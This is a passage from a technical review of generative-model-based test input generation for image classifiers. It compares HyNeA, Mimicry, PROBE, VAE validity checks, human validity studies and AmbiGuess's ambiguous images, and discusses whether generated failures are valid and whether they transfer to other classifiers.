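All four researchers behind HyNeA had also worked on Mimicry, but they did not run it as published. For what they considered a fair comparison, they replaced Mimicry's two objectives with HyNeA's pixel distance and cross-entropy. The original objectives reward an even split between two classes and variety among the weight lists. They also allowed about 2,700 queries per image, compared with 15,000 in the original experiments.

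Giving both programs the same goal is a reasonable way to test which meets it better, but this goal suits HyNeA, which can alter a few details of a picture. Mimicry can only blend the picture with another one. Photographs of different animals rarely match pixel by pixel, so almost any blend that changes the classifier's prediction will score badly on pixel distance.

The new objectives may also fill Mimicry's population with useless candidates. The weight list that keeps every layer of the original has a pixel distance of zero, so in a search that keeps the objectives separate, no list that produces a different picture can dominate it. Lists close to it are nearly as hard to dominate. None of these lists changes the prediction, which could be one reason why Mimicry failed on 5 to 18 per cent of its seeds.

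The escape ratio was 0.07 in Mimicry's own ImageNet experiment and 0.52 in this comparison, which used a similar WideResNet but different classes, a different query budget and different wording for the measure. The published Mimicry may therefore control the second class much better than this comparison suggests.

The change of objectives does not explain the human judgements as easily. People recognised the seed's class in 19 per cent of the ImageNet images from the original Mimicry and 29 per cent of those from the altered version, though for the altered version they only had to confirm a class named in the question. For HyNeA, the figure was 79 per cent. Some of this lead must come from REPA-E, a newer generator than Mimicry's StyleGAN. The team estimates that Mimicry's search would take about 1,149 seconds per image with a diffusion model, but they did not run that version, so the benefit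 of the better generator cannot be separated from that of the gradient search.

### Faces and road scenes

HyNeA also works on classifiers that do not choose a single class, such as the CelebA classifier, which gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each of 40 facial attributes. In 100 generated faces, HyNeA changed the targeted answer every time, but it also changed an average of 11 per cent of the other answers. GIFTbench changed the targeted answer in 47 per cent of cases and Mimicry in 1 per cent. The StyleGAN for faces takes no attribute as input, so Mimicry had no suitable second image to mix in. It could probably have found one by drawing random faces until the classifier detected the attribute.

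*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* calls these changes misclassifications, but nobody checked the faces, and the label before the change was the classifier's own answer. If the search removes a person's glasses and the classifier stops reporting glasses, the classifier is right. The paper itself describes the method as making an attribute appear or disappear.

For road scenes, the system under test was YOLOv8, which finds and names the objects in a picture. HyNeA averages the cross-entropy over the five most confident detections. It changed the predicted class of all of them in every scene, using about six queries, while GIFTbench changed 72 per cent with about 232. The scenes in the published examples stay largely intact, but the paper doesn't report how many scenes still contained the original object. That count matters because missing a car is a serious fault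 only if the car is still in the picture.

### Testing detectors of generated images

Detecting AI-generated images is one task with detailed pictures that avoids this labelling problem. The detector has two classes, real and generated, and every image a diffusion model produces belongs to the second. The correct label is therefore known without inspecting the image, and it stays correct however much a search alters the image.

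Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, present PROBE, which uses such a detector to steer Stable Diffusion. Like GASTeN, PROBE trains the generator against the classifier once and then draws as many pictures as needed. It trains only LoRA weights in the generator's attention layers, using 20,000 captions of photographs as prompts. The loss for a picture $x$ is

$$L=-\log\big(1-p_{\text{fake}}(x)\big)+\lambda\,\|h(x)-h(x_0)\|^2.$$

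Here $p_{\text{fake}}$ is the probability the detector assigns to "generated", and $x_0$ is the picture the unmodified generator makes from the same noise and prompt. $h$ extracts features with VGG-19, a trained image classifier, so the second term keeps the new picture visually close to $x_0$. Without this term, the pictures became distorted and no longer matched their prompts.

The first term of the loss falls from 4.6 at a detector output of 0.99 to 0.69 at an output of 0.5 and 0.05 at an output of 0.05. It keeps falling past the decision boundary, whereas GASTeN's confusion distance is lowest at the boundary. Cao and colleagues call the resulting images boundary-induced samples, but the loss also rewards images that the detector confidently classifies as real photographs.

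They then fine-tuned the detector on a mix of real photographs, ordinary generated pictures and the new ones. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on real and generated pictures), averaged over seven test collections. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Detector | Before | After PROBE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.5% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2 | 87.4% | 93.9% |

PROBE improved ResNet-50 more than extra training data alone did. On five of the collections, extra pictures from the unmodified generator raised ResNet-50's score from 62.9 to 67.5 per cent. Adversarial changes to the pixels raised it to 70.6 per cent, adversarial changes to the latent vectors to 70.2, and PROBE to 76.0. At least for this task, changing the generator's weights produced more useful pictures than changing its latent vectors. The first round of steering and retraining added 14.6 percentage points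 to the seven-collection average, and the next two added 1.3 and 0.7 points.

The gains depend on what Stable Diffusion can generate. ResNet-50 improved greatly on images from several related diffusion models, but its scores stayed below 50 per cent on images from BigGAN and DALL·E 2. It also scored close to chance on Firefly images, with 46.9 per cent in one collection and 56.7 per cent in another. DINOv2, which started from much broader training, also improved on images from other kinds of generator. Its average rose from 83.7 to 93.8 per cent on a further test with six GANs and one autoregressive model.

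Cao and colleagues scored picture quality automatically and report no human ratings, so some of the pictures that the detector got wrong may not fool a person. The retrained detectors provide better evidence that the failures were useful. ResNet-50 improved from 66.8 to 81.3 per cent on WildRF, a collection of pictures from social media, none of which came from the search.

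## Whether a generated failure is a valid test

Except in special tasks such as detecting generated images, a person has to look at each image to tell whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator changed the correct label, for example by turning a 4 into a 9. Most teams did this only for their own test generator, and they asked people different questions, so their validity percentages are hard to compare. Two studies applied the same checks to several generators.

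### A check based on reconstruction

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a VAE to judge whether images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic were valid. DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic calculation to find inputs that activate chosen neurons. None of the three programs searches a latent space, so the results apply to pixel changes.

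The VAE learns from the same training images as the classifier. Its decoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every pixel, so the program can encode an image $x$, decode it, and calculate how probable the original pixels are under the reconstruction:

$$\log p(x)=-\sum_i\left[\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\log\sigma_i+\tfrac12\log 2\pi\right].$$

The check rejects images that score below a threshold. To set it, Dola and colleagues ran the VAE on real test images and on images from an unrelated dataset, Fashion-MNIST for the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 for the SVHN house numbers. They chose the threshold that best separated the two groups. Its F-measure, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect separation, was 0.99 on MNIST and 0.94 on SVHN.

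They then tested four classifiers for each data set. On MNIST, the VAE rejected over 90 per cent of DeepXplore's images with a covered rectangle and under 1 per cent of those with small dark patches. For changes in lighting, it rejected 94 per cent of the images made for one classifier, 63 per cent for another, and under 1 per cent for the other two. It rejected 36 to 46 per cent of DLFuzz's images for three of the MNIST classifiers and under 1 per cent for the fourth. On SVHN, it rejected 9 to 20 per cent of DLFuzz's images. It rejected every image from DeepConcolic. The average rejection rate over all programs and classifiers was 42 per cent.

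In this study, an "invalid" image is one unlike the training images, though it may still be recognisable. Guo and colleagues had found no changed content in their DLFuzz images. The formula shows how a clear digit can fail the check. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image, and the VAE gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A faint grey of 0.05 then lowers the log-probability by $0.05^2/(2\times0.01^2)=12.5$. At the edge of a stroke, where the standard deviation might be 0.3, an error of 0.3 lowers it by only 0.5. A readable digit can therefore be rejected because a few hundred background pixels are slightly grey.

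The result also depends on which generative model the check uses. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, the check rejected all of DLFuzz's digits and more than 60 per cent of its house numbers.

### People and five generators

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to classify images from five programs: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, Dunn and colleagues' feature perturbation method, and DeepJanus. Each program made 100 failing images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus made none for ImageNet because it had no usable description of the photographs. SINVAD used BigGAN instead of its VAE for ImageNet. All the digit searches started from a 5, and all the ImageNet searches started from a pizza.

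Two people judged whether each image was valid, and Riccio and Tonella dropped an image when the two judgments differed. The "valid" column gives the share of the remaining images that were judged valid, and the next column gives the share of valid images that kept the seed's label. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the number of confirmed classifier mistakes among all the images generated.

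| Data set | Program | Valid | Label-preserving, of valid | Confirmed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 69 of 100 |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 98 of 100 |
| | SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 56 of 100 |
| | Feature perturbation | 99% | 54% | 50 of 100 |
| | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 89 of 100 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 41 of 100 |
| | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 35 of 100 |
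| | SINVAD | 90% | 9% | 6 of 100 |
| | Feature perturbation | 81% | 46% | 28 of 100 |
| | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 4 of 100 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 17 of 20 |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 19 of 20 |
| | SINVAD | 60% | 83% | 5 of 20 |
| | Feature perturbation | 100% | 100% | 20 of 20 |

A high validity rate is weak evidence that the failures are real. On SVHN, people recognised a house number in 90 per cent of SINVAD's images, but the digit was usually no longer the original 5. An automatic count would give 100 failures, of which people confirmed 6. On MNIST, the two programs with generative models had the lowest label preservation rates, 58 and 54 per cent, although nearly all their images were valid.

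The 50 per cent figure for DLFuzz on SVHN is surprising, since small pixel changes should rarely turn a 5 into another digit. Some of the photographs include neighbouring digits, and people may have read the wrong one. DLFuzz's changes can also accumulate, because it limits each step but not the total. The study includes no ratings of the unaltered seeds, which would show how much of the loss was due to the changes.

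The feature perturbation method's perfect score on ImageNet comes from 20 images of one class. A method that succeeded 86 per cent of the time would get 20 out of 20 in about one of every 20 such tests. Dunn and colleagues had themselves found a rate of around 80 per cent over many classes.

### Automated validators against people

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automated validators on these images. One, DAIV, is the VAE check by Dola and colleagues. The other, SelfOracle, measures how badly a VAE reconstructs an image and needs no unrelated data set. It fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images and sets a threshold that only a chosen share of those errors should exceed. The share used here was 0.01 per cent, so SelfOracle should reject about 6 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits.

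The validators agreed with people about validity in 78 per cent of cases on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. A validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people in 88 per cent of cases, averaged the same way, because people judged most of the images valid.

The validators did worse on invalid images. People rejected 26 of the images from SINVAD and the feature perturbation method, and neither validator caught any of them. Both validators accepted every ImageNet image. Riccio and Tonella attribute the missed ImageNet cases to the richness of the training photographs. A VAE trained on them learns edges, textures and colours that it can combine to rebuild almost anything, including a patchwork of parts that shows no object.

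The validators also rejected many images that people could read. On MNIST, DAIV rejected 59 valid DLFuzz digits and 65 valid DeepXplore digits, which fits the grey-background example. On SVHN, people recognised a digit in 46 of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, but both validators rejected all 46 because the training photographs are in colour.

Neither validator checks the label, so a 5 that has become a well-drawn 6 passes because it resembles the training images. Later work reflects this limitation. *XMutant* (2025) reports checks with SelfOracle but also asks people whether inputs are valid and keep their labels. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) replaces the single reconstruction error with thirteen image measures and uses active learning, in which a program selects the examples most useful to label.

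### True ambiguity

An image can be valid and still have no single correct label. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an image $x$ as truly ambiguous if $P(c\mid x)$, the probability that $x$ belongs to class $c$, is above zero for more than one class. This definition depends on the task, not the classifier. Better training can't remove the ambiguity, because the image lacks the information needed to decide.

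The decision boundary is specific to one trained classifier and moves when a developer retrains it. An image on the boundary may be ambiguous, but it may also be a smudge or a clear digit that this classifier has learned badly. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 MNIST test images for which a classifier's output was most spread out over the classes, and considered only 18 of them possibly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were invalid, and others were ordinary digits that the classifier should have recognised. They chose the 18 subjectively, but a fairly large error in that choice would not change the conclusion.

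Their program AmbiGuess makes ambiguous images without consulting any classifier under test. It works on two classes at a time, since in a latent space with all ten digits the path from 0 to 7 might run through the 4s. For each pair it proceeds as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on real images of the two classes. A discriminator compares the encodings with samples from a chosen distribution, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The distribution has one cluster per class, for example around $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, with little between them.
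2. Divide the area between the clusters into a grid and estimate the class probabilities at the centre of each cell.
3. Discard cells where the two probabilities differ by more than a limit.
4. Draw points from the remaining cells, favouring those where a small move changes the decoded image most, so that the images vary.
5. Decode each point, and keep the image if its own two probabilities are close enough.

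If the encodings followed the chosen clusters exactly and both classes were equally common, the probability of the first class would be

$$P(c_1\mid z)=\frac{p(z\mid c_1)}{p(z\mid c_1)+p(z\mid c_2)}.$$

For clusters with a standard deviation of 1, the point $(-0.05,0)$ gives 57 and 43 per cent. This is within the limit of 25 percentage points used for the published test images. The point $(-0.2,0)$ gives 77 and 23 per cent, which exceeds it. In practice, AmbiGuess takes the probabilities from the discriminator's outputs. This is a rough substitute, because a discriminator learns to tell two sources apart and does not directly measure density.

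Weiss and colleagues used AmbiGuess to make 10,000 ambiguous test images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Classifiers trained on both the original data and images generated and labelled by AmbiGuess ranked the two intended classes highest for 95 per cent of the digits and 87 per cent of the clothes. For classifiers trained only on the original data, the figures were 32 and 14 per cent. Weiss and colleagues included ambiguous images in training so that unfamiliarity would not be mistaken for ambiguity. This is a fair reason, but the higher figures partly reflect the classifiers' training on AmbiGuess's labels.

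They looked through 300 images from each set and found few bad digits, such as an obvious 0 with a barely visible line meant to make it a possible 1. Many of the clothing images were overlays of two items, like a shoe and a bag, that no camera would produce. They did not run a study with other people, but they recommend one as future work.

The same paper casts doubt on AmbiguousMNIST, the dataset that seemed to confirm ConvNext's overconfidence in the AmbiGAN experiments. According to Weiss and colleagues, 37 per cent of its images have labels that name only one class, so ConvNext's near certainty on some of those images may have been justified.

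### Four cases

Whether an output counts as a fault depends on both the image and the classifier's confidence.

| | Classifier confident | Classifier unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear image** | Correct if it names the right class, a fault if it names another | A fault, even if the right class is slightly ahead |
| **Ambiguous image** | A fault: the classifier is overconfident | Correct behaviour |

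The most obvious failure is a clear 4 that the classifier labels a 9 with 99 per cent probability. If the classifier instead gives a clear 4 a 51 per cent probability of being a 4 and 49 per cent of being a 9, an accuracy score counts the result as correct. But the classifier has still failed to recognise an easy digit, and a slight change in the handwriting could change the label to 9.

Suppose half of all people read an ambiguous image as a 4 and half as a 9. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the label. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for each digit has a loss of 0.69 whichever label a person chooses. One that outputs 0.99 for the 4 has a loss of 0.01 half the time and 4.61 the other half, an average of 2.31. The even split is therefore the best possible answer, and retraining the classifier to be certain would make it worse. But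 a classifier that splits its probability between 0 and 1 on this image has made a mistake, because people read the image as a 4 or a 9.

The ideal output for an ambiguous image matches how people divide over its label, and that division is often uneven. Under the definition by Weiss and colleagues, an image that 99 per cent of people call a 4 and 1 per cent call a 9 is truly ambiguous, but a confident "4" is still the right output. A measure that compares every output with 0.5, like the hubris score, is therefore fair only for images on which people split almost evenly.

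A boundary search looks for images the classifier is unsure about, so its images belong in the right-hand column of the table. The tester can't tell from the classifier's output which row they belong in. People's answers about Mimicry's images suggest that many of the digits were ambiguous and many of the CIFAR-10 pictures were clear. Weiss and colleagues expect a classifier to improve if it is retrained on clear images near the boundary, but not necessarily if it is retrained on ambiguous ones.

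Small panels can miss ambiguity. If an image could equally well be a 4 or a 9, two people will name the same digit half the time, but five will all agree only about 6 per cent of the time. How a study handles disagreements also matters. Riccio and Tonella dropped images when the pair disagreed about validity, and the 2025 benchmark counted them as rejected. The two assessors in the study by Merabishvili and colleagues discussed each disagreement until they agreed, which gives an ambiguous image a definite verdict. Reporting how the original answers were split would preserve the evidence of ambiguity.

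### Generators and validators with the same gaps

A generator trained on the classifier's own training data is likely to miss whatever that data lacks. Suppose the training digits include no 7 with a bar across the stem. The classifier may fail on barred 7s, but a VAE trained on the same digits will rarely generate one. If a tester gets one from elsewhere, a validator trained on those digits may reject it as unlike the data. In either case, the failure would go undetected.

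The results by Riccio and Tonella support this objection. Both validators accepted all 26 invalid images from the programs that use generative models, and rejected every readable house number from DeepJanus, which does not learn from the data. A validator of this kind therefore tends to accept the errors of similar models and reject valid tests from outside the training data.

Some published improvements are more directly circular. Dola and colleagues added the VAE's probability to DeepXplore's objective and obtained 5.6 times as many valid images on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. They used the same VAE to check validity, so the experiment shows that the search can find more images that pass the VAE's check, but not that people would accept more of the images. Weiss and colleagues raise a similar objection to AmbiguousMNIST, whose images were selected using methods for detecting a classifier's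 uncertainty. The dataset is therefore unsuitable for comparing such methods, because the selection could favor or penalize those similar to the ones used to choose the images.

Human checks partly answer the circularity objection. If people see a 4 and the classifier labels it 9, the classifier is wrong, wherever the generator's training data came from. But circularity still makes a low failure count weaker evidence that a classifier is sound, because people can't check images that the generator never made.

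Filling the gaps in a training set requires other sources. Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev were trained on far more pictures than any of the classifiers here, so they can generate things that a particular training set lacks. Fine-tuning them on that training set may remove some of this advantage. DeepJanus varies the shape of a digit directly, and a written requirement can specify a barred 7. Changing only the model's architecture helps less. PixelCNN++ gave different verdicts from the VAE, but it was trained on the same images.

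Riccio and Tonella suggest using a generative model to make new seeds, a validator to filter them, and a program like DLFuzz to make small pixel changes to the seeds that pass. If people also labelled the seeds, the labels would be fairly reliable, at least for digits as clear as MNIST's. This would find failures close to new images, but the generator would still determine which new images the tester gets.

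### Do the failures matter beyond the test?

A failure that other classifiers share might point to a common weakness. In *GIST*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) studied whether a tester can reuse images generated for one classifier on another. They trained ten networks of each of five designs on CIFAR-10. For each network, they generated 1,000 images with the feature perturbation method and another 1,000 with a pixel-changing program. To test a new network, their method picks the images made for the existing networks most similar to it, such as networks that make the same predictions on the training data.

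They group a network's failures into fault types by clustering its internal activations. If $F_O$ is the set of fault types that freshly generated tests would reveal in the new network, and $F_R$ the set that the reused tests reveal, the score is

$$\frac{|F_R\cap F_O|}{|F_O|}.$$

If fresh tests reveal ten types and the reused tests reveal seven of them, the score is 0.7. Tambon and colleagues conclude that testers can use similarity between networks to identify useful test sets, and that reusing test sets scales better than generating new ones for every network.

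However, they define a fault as an output that differs from the image's assigned label. If an image of a 4 has become a real 9 but is still labelled 4, every good classifier would "fail" on it, and the failure would transfer perfectly. Failures that transfer everywhere may thus be a sign of wrong labels, so transfer is informative only after people have confirmed the labels. In the best evidence with confirmed labels, a network without adversarial training correctly read nearly all the human-confirmed digits generated by Song and colleagues. Those failures were real, but mostly specific to the classifiers the search had targeted. The HyNeA paper of 2026 reports no test of transfer.

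The evidence on retraining is better. AdvMix improved a smile classifier's accuracy on real photographs, and PROBE improved a detector's accuracy on pictures from social media. In both cases, the labels were fairly likely to be correct, because AdvMix changed only fine styles and every PROBE picture was generated. These gains may not extend to SINVAD on house numbers, because most of those images no longer showed the seed's digit, and retraining on them with the old labels would train the classifier to make mistakes.

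In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) search a simulator for difficult scenes and use a GAN to make them look realistic. Retraining on these images improved a network for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, more than retraining on images from the other methods they compared. The abstract does not specify whether accuracy was measured on real images, and segmentation differs from classifying whole images.

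None of these studies establishes whether generated failures predict the errors that a classifier makes in use. The closest evidence comes from planted faults, such as the swapped labels that SINVAD's escape rate detected, but experimenters chose those faults. A direct test would record before deployment which classes and visual features a search marks as weak, then have people label a random sample of the images that the classifier receives in use. If the classifier's errors on that sample were concentrated in the marked groups more than its ordinary test-set errors would predict, the search would have given the developer useful information about the deployed classifier.
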